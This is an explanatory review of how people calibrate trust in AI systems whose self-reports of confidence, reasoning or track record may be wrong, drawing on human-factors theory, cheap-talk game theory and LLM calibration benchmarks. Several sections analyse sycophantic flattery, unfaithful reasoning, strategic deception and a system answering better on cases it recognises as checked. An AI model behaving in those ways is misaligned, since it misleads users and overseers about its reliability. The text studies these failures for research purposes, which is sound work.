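# Calibrated human trust in AI systems that may misrepresent their own reliability

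## What calibrated trust means and which cues it depends on

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what a system can actually do, both overall and from one case to the next. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers first applied it to autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. People who use artificial intelligence (AI) are now usually given the same advice, to trust a system as far as it is reliable. To follow it, they need some knowledge of how reliable the system is. With large language models, the AI systems that answer questions in ordinary prose, much of that knowledge comes from the models' own output, since an answer often includes a degree of certainty, a set of reasons or an account of the work behind it. These statements can be wrong even if the answer is correct, and a person who carefully adjusts their trust to wrong statements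 will trust the model too much or too little.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the source of the standard definitions, begins with two opposite kinds of failure. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Human-factors researchers call it misuse when people rely on automation beyond what it can do, and disuse when they reject automation that can do the job.

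Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting, checking or rejecting the system's output. To connect the two, Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions. Other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or may distrust it but still use it because they trust their own skill even less.

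How much people say they trust an AI system can differ widely from how much they rely on it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did. Yet *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026; XAI stands for explainable AI) points out that much research still measures trust with a single overall rating. A rating of trust alone cannot show whether that trust is calibrated, because calibration depends on how trust compares with the system's capability.

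Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. As fractions:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers the user accepts}}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers the user rejects}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

Some experimenters count only certain cases. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, includes only those in which the user's own first answer differed from the system's, which leaves out agreement the user would have reached anyway.

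### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information people need to form trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record, reliability and predictability. Process is how the system works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the user can understand them. Purpose is why the system exists and whether the user is using it as its designers intended. In trust between people, purpose corresponds to benevolence. Lee and See also include under purpose the question of whether the other party has a "motive to lie", an idea they take from 1950s research on persuasion.

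Users also infer one basis of trust from another. A good record suggests sound algorithms, and a clear statement of a machine's purpose can produce trust before the machine has a record. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it highly from the start. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases, but it can collapse quickly when it rests on only one.

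Lee and See were cautious about applying the category of purpose, used for trust in people, to machines. They wrote that automation "lacks intentionality" and that any intentions it embodies belong to its designers. They added that people may still attribute motives to automation as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human features such as speech. This caution matters more for a system that converses than for a pump controller, because users may take fluent and friendly wording as evidence of good will.

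A transparency cue is anything a designer shows users to help them judge a system's performance, process or purpose. Lee and See recommend showing the system's past performance, revealing intermediate results in a form operators can follow, and relating the system's purpose to users' goals. Their first recommendation, however, is to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Some cues raise trust whether or not the system is trustworthy. In a survey they cite of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as its response speed, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were also more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures.

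A self-report is a transparency cue that the system itself writes. Stated confidence, meaning the probability or verbal certainty that a system attaches to its answer, substitutes for a performance record. An explanation substitutes for a view of the process, and a system's account of its own actions bears on both process and purpose. Unlike a boiler's gauge, which is separate from the boiler, a language model's statement about its answer comes from the same source as the answer, so a fault in the model can affect both.

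### The National Academies' reservations

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, applied this account to AI, using Lee and See's definition of trust. The committee wrote it for a wing of the Air Force Research Laboratory and focused mostly on military teams, but the argument is general. The committee judged that a team of people and AI will outperform either working alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time.

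The report's fifth chapter divides transparency into display transparency, which gives a real-time picture of what the system is doing, and explainability, which gives the reasons for an action or recommendation, usually afterwards. The evidence for display transparency is fairly good. The National Academies committee reviews experiments including one by Mercado and colleagues (2016), who varied how much an automated agent disclosed. Adding the agent's reasoning to a basic display raised correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty raised correct use by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%. The uncertainty information mainly helped people reject bad advice, which it can do only if the agent reports its uncertainty accurately. The committee found mixed results on whether such information also increases trust, and asked for more research on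 how best to present it.

Explanations tend to increase trust. The committee cites experiments in which they did so without giving the recipient any meaningful new information, which creates a risk of over-reliance.

The National Academies committee questions the framework itself in its seventh chapter, on trust. Most of the literature on trust in teams, AI and automation assumes that the parties share a goal, and the committee holds that any such assumption "merits examination". It is mainly concerned about goals that drift apart in fast-changing or adversarial settings. For instance, a squadron's local aim may come to conflict with a wider strategic one, and an AI system that works from broader information than its human partner may then appear to act against that partner. The committee does not develop the case of a system that misreports its own reliability, but its point applies there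 too, because users can safely take a self-report at face value only if the system's output serves their interest in knowing the truth.

The committee also suggests, as a working hypothesis, that active suspicion is a different mode of thought from looking for reasons to trust. A person might doubt a system because it performs badly or because they suspect someone has hacked it, and evidence that settles one doubt may not settle the other. If the hypothesis is right, a single scale from distrust to trust is incomplete.

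The committee wants systems to be directable as well as transparent, so that people can influence what a system does. Seeing that a system has gone wrong is of limited use to someone who cannot stop or redirect it.

Calibrated trust does not guarantee better results. The committee cites conflicting experimental findings and partly explains them by drawing on Zhang and colleagues (2020): calibration makes no difference when the person and the system have closely correlated strengths and weaknesses. If both fail on the same cases, a user who knows when the system will fail still cannot do better without it.

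### The right level and the right cases

The word "calibrated" is also ambiguous, because it covers both having the right average level of trust and being able to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. A person can have the right average level of trust without being able to discriminate.

Suppose a system gives ten answers, seven of them right. Ann accepts those seven and rejects the three wrong ones. Ben also accepts seven answers, but two of those are wrong, and he rejects two right ones.

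| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Right answers accepted | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Over-reliance | 0% | 67% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 29% |

Ann and Ben each review ten answers from a system that is right 70% of the time, and each accepts seven, so both look perfectly calibrated on average. Ann accepts all seven right answers and rejects the three wrong ones. Ben accepts five of the seven right answers (71%) and two of the three wrong ones (67%), which is hardly better than choosing at random. If each correct acceptance or rejection earns one point, Ann scores ten and Ben scores six, one fewer than he would have scored by accepting everything.

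Lee and See had seen part of this. Besides calibration they defined resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely it follows a particular function of the machine or its state at a particular moment. Guo, Wu, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the distinction into a measurement:

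$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

Here $R$ is the expected score of a fully rational decision-maker, and $B$ is the actual person's score. $R^m$ is the best score achievable by someone who relies on the system exactly as often as that person but perceives perfectly how likely the system and the human are to be right on each task. $\Delta$ puts both losses on a common scale. If the available information can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, then in the example $R$ and $R^m$ are both ten, and Ben's entire four-point shortfall is discrimination loss. Telling him that the system is right 70% of the time would not help him find the three wrong answers.

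Recent work on reliance focuses on whether users can distinguish good advice from bad. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, which they describe as adopting advice only when it is correct, or being able to tell correct from incorrect advice. They argue that neither trust ratings nor simple agreement rates can measure it. A user who always agrees with a highly accurate system will do well on most measures without evaluating any of its advice.

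### Calibration of the system's own confidence

Engineers use "calibration" for a property of the system as well. A system's stated confidence is well calibrated if, among all the answers to which it attaches 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure of departures from this is expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini and colleagues proposed in 2015. To compute it, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains, one sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

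$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In this formula $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average stated confidence. Because the formula takes absolute values, it gives the size of the error and hides its direction. A system is overconfident in a bin when $\text{conf}(B_m) > \text{acc}(B_m)$, and overconfident on the whole when its average confidence exceeds its overall accuracy:

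$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) > 0$$

If the system states 90% confidence in each of the same ten answers and seven are right, its ECE is 0.20, all of it overconfidence. If it states 70% each time, its ECE is zero, but Ben still can't tell which three answers to reject. If it instead states 100% for five answers, all of them right, and 40% for the other five, two of them right, its ECE is again zero, but Ben can now accept the first five and check the rest. A low ECE, like a correct average level of trust, is therefore possible even when the stated confidence doesn't help Ben separate right answers from wrong ones.

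ECE also has technical weaknesses. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that whoever computes it must choose the bins, and that one wildly incorrect prediction may barely change the score. A good score therefore doesn't protect a user who acts on that prediction.

All these quantities require knowing which answers were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, see this as a limit on the whole approach of calibrating trust. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The recommendation was accurate and the hiker's trust in it was warranted, but path length was the wrong criterion. Benk and Sokol argue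 that calibration presupposes a known right answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of goals and options, whereas an AI system may change what its user believes or wants during the exchange. They accept that the approach works for well-defined problems. Their objection narrows the range of decisions for which calibrated trust is a sufficient aim, but it gives no reason to accept an AI's self-reports more readily outside that range, where the user has even less to check them against.

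A self-report can mislead in four ways. A system is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. It is sycophantic when it tends to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right, so its agreement is weak evidence that they are. Its reasoning is unfaithful when its explanation, or the reasoning trace it writes before answering, does not reflect what actually produced the answer. It is strategically deceptive when it causes a false belief that contradicts what it internally represents as true, in a way that serves a goal. The person deceived may mistake this for an honest error.

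## Theory: when a system's report about itself carries information

A report about an answer is informative only if it tends to come out differently for right answers than for wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference is enough. Consider a system that is right 70% of the time and attaches the label "sure" or "unsure" to each answer. Before looking at the label, a user should hold odds of 7 to 3 that the answer is right. The label "sure" changes those odds as follows:

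$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{sure})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{sure})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{sure}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{sure}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If a system gets 70 out of 100 answers right, and labels 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones "sure", then 63 right answers and 9 wrong ones carry the label. A "sure" answer therefore has an 87.5% chance of being right. Right answers are three times as likely as wrong ones to get the label, so the label raises the odds from 7 to 3 to 7 to 1. If the system instead labels 98% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones "sure", right answers are only slightly more likely to get the label, and the chance rises only to about 72%. If it labels every answer "sure", the chance stays at 70%.

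| "Sure" on right answers | "Sure" on wrong answers | Chance right if "sure" | Chance right if "unsure" | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 25% | 84 |
| 98% | 90% | 72% | 32% | 72 |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | label never appears | 70 |

The last column assumes a user who accepts every "sure" answer and rejects every "unsure" one. In each row, the chances that an answer is correct given each label, weighted by how often the label appears, average 70%. So if one label justifies more trust in the answers it marks, the other must justify less trust in the rest.

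The formula also requires two rates that the label does not provide. A user who assumes the rates in the first row when the system's actual rates are those in the last can apply the formula correctly and still be 87.5% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. Learning the true rates helps, but how much depends on how the report departs from the truth.

### Fixed bias and noise

Suppose the designers of the first system replace "sure" with "certain" and "unsure" with "sure". Every label now overstates the system's reliability, and "sure" marks answers that are right only 25% of the time. A user who knows about the change loses no information, because the new labels still separate the same two groups of answers. Similarly, if a system always overstates its numerical confidence by 15 points, the user can subtract 15. There is some experimental evidence that people learn such corrections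 from ground-truth feedback, in which an outside source shows them which answers were right. The correction fails only at the top of the scale, where true chances of 85% and 95% are both reported as 100% and the user can't tell them apart.

Suppose instead that the first system's labels are noisy, with a coin toss deciding half of them. "Sure" then appears on 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so a "sure" answer is right 80% of the time and an "unsure" one 54%. A user who knows about the coin can avoid overconfidence by trusting the labels less, but cannot tell which labels came from the coin. Because even "unsure" answers are now more likely right than wrong, a user who can only accept or reject does best to accept every answer. That gives 70 correct decisions per 100, the same as with no labels. The labels still help a user who can check the "unsure" answers. Averaging several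 reports reduces noise if their errors are independent, which is doubtful when all the reports come from the same model.

### Reports that follow the user's belief

A sycophantic system's report depends on what the user already thinks. Suppose a user proposes an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, and the system replies "sure" to every proposal. The reply is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, so the chance stays at 70%. But a user who mistakes the replies for the first system's, and treats each as independent evidence, will raise their estimate to 87.5% after one "sure", 95% after two and 98% after three.

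Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general version of this. A user sees some initial data $d_0$, forms beliefs $p(h\mid d_0)$ about the possible hypotheses, and tells a chatbot one hypothesis $h^*$, picked with a probability equal to their belief in it. An unbiased chatbot would reply with data from the real process, and over many rounds the user would converge on the truth. A sycophantic one replies with data $d_1$ that fit $h^*$. The user does not know this and updates as usual. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might have named and the data the chatbot might have returned, the user's new belief in any hypothesis $h$ is

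$$\sum_{d_1}\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)\;=\;p(h\mid d_0)$$

The fraction is the user's belief after seeing $d_1$. The sum to its right is how often the chatbot produces $d_1$, and it equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel and leave the user's initial belief. Belief in the true hypothesis therefore does not grow on average across users, even though each user keeps receiving examples that fit their own guess and becomes steadily more certain of it. The user's only mistake is to assume that the examples come from the world, so the proof does not rely on wishful thinking or confirmation bias.

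Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct, and received another sequence from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The game was always the same, but the chatbot's instructions varied. For example, if someone guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, while one told to disconfirm it might offer 2-8-14.

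| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random among even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction, but told to flatter | 11.8% | not given separately |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm users' guesses. Its users found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, and they became more confident while failing. The evidence is weaker for some of the smaller differences. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance, and 16% of the people who saw random sequences dropped out before giving a final rating, against 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The task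 was also abstract, low-stakes and only about five minutes long. Still, the confirming chatbot's sequences all obeyed the true rule, so it misled people only by choosing which true examples to show.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who doesn't know that a chatbot may flatter them or invent evidence. The user starts undecided between a true and a false claim, and voices one or the other in each of 100 rounds. Each round, the chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5. With some probability it flatters the user by reporting, or inventing, whatever best supports the opinion they have just voiced; otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. The user became at least 99% confident in the false claim at some point in half of the conversations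 with a chatbot that always flattered, but almost never with an impartial one. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm than one that flattered equally often, which suggests that evidence chosen to fit an unaware user's beliefs misleads them more than random false evidence does.

Two remedies reduced the risk, but not to the level of an impartial chatbot. When Chandra and colleagues barred the chatbot from inventing evidence, it could still mislead by choosing which true evidence to present. In the second remedy, they told the user correctly how the chatbot chose its replies, but the user had to infer how often it flattered. This user learned to discount a chatbot that flattered most of the time, but one that flattered occasionally still fooled the user more often than an impartial chatbot did. Selected truths misled this informed user more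 than inventions did, probably because they are harder to detect statistically. The remaining risk for such a user is small, though. By Bayes' rule, someone who has a correct model of their source and starts from even odds will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood no more than about 1% of the time on average, but real users have no such model.

### Reports chosen for their effect

A system's reports may also depend on what they will make the user do. Suppose training rewards a system whenever a user accepts its answer, right or wrong. If users accept "sure" answers more often than "unsure" ones, the reward favours "sure" on every answer, and the label belongs in the last row of the first table. Economists study such cases as games of cheap talk, in which an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. The sender can choose any message without penalty, the message binds no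 one, and the receiver cannot verify it. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

Every game of cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to make them depend on the truth, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. In some games, babbling is the only equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024) gives two kinds in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course: games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, and games in which the receiver chooses between two actions and the sender prefers the same one whatever the truth, as with the system whose reward depends on acceptance.

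Most conflicts of interest are less complete. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens in between. In the standard example, the truth is a number $\omega$ that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. It can stand here for the chance that a particular answer is right. The receiver chooses a level of trust $a$ and wants it to equal $\omega$, while the sender wants it to be higher by a bias $b$:

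$$U_{\text{receiver}}=-(a-\omega)^2,\qquad U_{\text{sender}}=-(a-\omega-b)^2$$

Exact honesty cannot last. If the receiver believed every number, the sender would add $b$ to it. If the receiver then subtracted $b$, the sender would add more. Vague statements can survive, because a small exaggeration is no longer possible and a large one would overshoot. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains $\omega$. At each boundary the sender must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by $4b$. Since the lengths must add up to 1, their number is at most

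$$N(b)=\left\lceil -\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1+\tfrac{2}{b}}\,\right\rceil$$

With a bias of 0.12, there can be two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender at the boundary would like a trust level of 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. With a bias of 0.01, seven intervals are possible. From 0.25 upwards there is only one, so the message carries no information, which is called babbling. As interests diverge, less can be communicated, and both sides lose. In this example, the sender would also be better off in a more informative equilibrium.

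Comparisons can be credible even when absolute claims are not. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants a buyer to take one of two goods and does not care which. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and learning this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a system whose only incentive is to be used might credibly rank two of its answers even if its claims to be sure of each carried no information. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, since a slight preference for selling one of the goods could undo them.

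### What makes reports credible again

A message becomes informative if the sender loses more by sending it when it is false. A manufacturer's warranty is the usual example, since it is expensive only for a product that breaks. In the running example, suppose the first system gains 1 whenever a user accepts an answer, users accept only "sure" answers, and the system loses $F$ for each "sure" answer that proves wrong. Of every 100 answers, 72 are good ones with an 87.5% chance of being right and 28 are doubtful ones with a 25% chance. Labelling a doubtful answer "sure" brings an average penalty of $0.75F$, which outweighs the gain of 1 if $F$ is more than 1⅓. For a good answer the average penalty is $0.125F$, so the system still labels it "sure" if $F$ is less than 8. Above that, the system does best by marking everything "unsure", which is just as uninformative as marking everything "sure".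 If someone checks only one answer in ten, at random, the penalty has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. Scoring rules, which reward stated probabilities according to the outcome, extend the idea from two labels to a whole scale.

Small penalties achieve less. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, combined free messages with ones that carry a penalty for falsification, and found that as the penalty shrinks, the result comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. Even a vanishing penalty may help rule out babbling. Wolitzky reports that, under some further conditions, only the most informative equilibrium survives if the sender faces a slight penalty for lying. The same holds if there is a small chance that the sender tells the truth regardless and, independently, a small chance that the receiver takes every message at face value.

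Verifiable disclosure works without penalties. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these models as the opposite extreme from cheap talk, because the sender may withhold information but cannot lie. A sender with excellent evidence will show it, so silence suggests that the evidence is less than excellent. A sender with merely good evidence then has a reason to show it too, and the same reasoning continues down to the sender with the worst evidence. This reasoning holds only if the receiver knows what kind of evidence the sender has and can notice when it is missing. Chandra and colleagues' truthful flatterer disclosed one genuine fact in each round and withheld the other, which the user had no way to demand.

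### Does a trained system fit the theory?

Bayes' rule requires only frequencies, so it applies even to a system with no interests, such as a thermometer. Cheap talk models make the stronger assumption that the sender has a stable preference and chooses messages to serve it. A language model may have no such preference. The bias may belong to its developer or be a by-product of training on users' approval, and it may vary with the wording of a request. If it varies unpredictably, a user can't correct for it by subtracting a constant, and it acts as noise. An unstable interest is therefore not obviously safer for the user than a stable one.

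It is also unclear which game a trained model would be playing. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) compares cheap talk with Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender can credibly commit in advance to a policy for revealing information. Suppose a system can identify its wrong answers, and a user accepts only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right. A system committed to labelling all 70 right answers "sure", along with 7 of the 30 wrong ones, would get all 77 accepted, since each would have about a 91% chance of being right. Without the commitment, the system would gain by labelling the other 23 "sure" as well, so the label would carry no information and the user would accept nothing. A model with fixed weights has something like a committed policy, since it does not adjust its reports as a particular user grows sceptical. But users cannot read the policy from the weights, and the developer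 may replace the model.

Retraining could introduce strategic pressure, and two studies of simple learning programs disagree about the result. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had a sender and a receiver both learn by trial and error over as many as ten million rounds. The pair usually settled into an equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game, and communicated less information as the bias grew. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) had only the sender learn, while the receiver always knew the sender's current policy and responded optimally. They proved that when the bias is above a small threshold, the sender's language never settles. In their simulations, each message became more exaggerated until it lost its meaning, and was later reused with a different one. Because the receiver kept up, the changing language carried more information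 than the best equilibrium and left both sides better off. They conjecture that if the receiver lags behind, communication might collapse into babbling. A person who learned to interpret one version of a model and then uses the next is similar to that slower receiver. However, both studies used programs that fill in small tables of values, which are very different from language models.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put language models in the sender's role. They gave eight models the true number, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected almost 40,000 messages. The table compares the share of possible information that the messages carried, from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full disclosure), with the most that any equilibrium allows. It leaves out one model that often failed to produce usable messages.

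| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information at best equilibrium | Information in models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically stated the true number plus the bias rather than giving a vague answer, and a receiver can undo this fixed distortion by subtraction. Instructions to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The newer reasoning models could often state a correct equilibrium interval when given the number of intervals, so inability does not explain their results. But the receiver in this test was a statistical procedure fitted to pairs of messages and true values, and vague messages would have increased the sender's losses. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about what models would do when vagueness benefits the sender. The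 bias also came from the prompt rather than from training. The experiment shows that cheap talk theory can fail to predict how language models report, but it does not show that their reports about their own reliability follow the same easily corrected pattern.

People do not behave exactly as the theory prescribes. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews laboratory work in which human senders reveal more than they should in equilibrium, and receivers give biased messages sometimes too much weight and sometimes too little. It also lists reputation and a reliable history of behaviour among the things that can make cheap talk credible.

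### Why a good track record can fail

A track record seems to avoid these difficulties, because it rests on results. It supports a conclusion about future answers only if the cases in it resemble the cases outside it, and a system's own behaviour can break that resemblance. Suppose a system is right in 98% of the cases that it can recognise as ones someone will check, and in 80% of all others. If people check a tenth of the cases, the record reads 98%, while the true rate is

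$$0.1\times 0.98+0.9\times 0.80=0.818$$

or about 82%. A longer record does not help. Statistical bounds on sampling error would tighten around 98%, the wrong number. Choosing the tenth at random does not help either if the system can still recognise the chosen cases by the time it answers. Partial recognition causes a smaller error of the same kind: if the system recognises only half of the checks, the record reads 89% and the truth is about 81%.

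This can happen without any intention to deceive. If training rewards accuracy only where someone measures it, a system may become better at the kinds of task that people measure. A system that pursues a goal can also gain by reporting accurately in many small cases and misreporting in the one where the user's trust is worth most. A record that counts all cases equally would not reveal this risk.

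Penalties also become less effective when a system can tell which answers will be checked. Suppose the earlier system, which is penalised for each wrong "sure" answer, can recognise the tenth of its answers that someone will check. It labels those answers honestly because of the penalty, and in the record of checked answers, 87.5% of those labelled "sure" are right. It faces no penalty on the rest, so it labels them all "sure", and each has a 70% chance of being right.

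## Tests of models: does stated confidence match accuracy?

To test a model's stated confidence, experimenters ask it questions with known answers, request a probability along with each answer, and compare the probabilities with which answers were right. Average confidence minus accuracy gives the model's overall overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by similar stated confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so overconfidence in one group doesn't cancel out underconfidence in another. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, needs a different measure. A common one is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence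 is no guide to which answers are right, and 1 if every right answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one.

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models six sets of questions. For multiple-choice questions, they asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a probability for every option. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right. The table gives averages over the 11 models for each set.

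| Question set | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test (LSAT-AR) | 84% | 59% |
| Judging whether a supplied answer is true (HaluEval) | 69% | 52% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 82% |
| Predicting a person's age at death (LifeEval) | 61% | 53% |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 91% | 96% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 82% | 94% |

The models were overconfident on the hard sets and underconfident on the two easiest, so the overall gap depends on the mix of questions. A plain average of the six rows gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. In HaluEval, unlike the other tests, the experimenters presented each answer as the model's own earlier one and asked only how likely it was to be right, although about half of the answers were deliberately false. Average confidence in the answers was 96% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 54%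 for OpenAI's o3.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On the logic puzzles, four models got more than 95% right and the other seven got less than 46%. GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and stated 86% confidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 97% of the time and stated 98%. A user who subtracted the average overconfidence of 25 points from every model's stated confidence would greatly underestimate Gemini's accuracy. The set is also small, with 86 of the original 230 questions, because Michael and colleagues kept only those to which every model gave a usable reply.

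Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 60% on hard ones, while confidence falls only from 85% to 80%. The model is then 10 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. A user could correct a fixed bias by subtracting a constant, but to correct this pattern they would need to know how hard each question was for that model.

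### A test with known probabilities

On ordinary questions an answer is simply right or wrong, so experimenters can judge confidence only over many answers. Michael and colleagues devised LifeEval to get a true probability for each one. A typical question gives the sex of an American who has reached a certain age, such as a man who has lived at least 25 years. It asks for a guess at his age at death and the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables list $q_i$, the chance that a person of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a person who has reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$ years, the true probability is

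$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i,\qquad S_i=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. The sum adds up the chances of dying at each age that would make the guess count as right. Changing the margin makes the question harder or easier without changing its subject.

With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2% when the actual probability was 9.6%, and with a margin of 20 years they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The models guessed about equally well but differed in their confidence. All but one guessed right between 53% and 55% of the time, and even perfect guesses would have been right only 56.8% of the time. The five reasoning models, which developers train to write out extended working before they answer, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The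 correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

Michael and colleagues also calculated how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. If a model's confidence never changed, each point of accuracy lost on harder questions would add a point of overconfidence, giving a slope of 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a slope of 0.053.

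Some models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. A judge model found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. Among replies with no sign of the tables, reasoning models still had a lower average ECE than chat models (0.044 versus 0.133), but DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each had fewer than 50 such replies. The best remaining evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely cited table values and had an ECE of 0.037 on 692 questions. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning and chat models differ in age and size.

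### Measurements of later models

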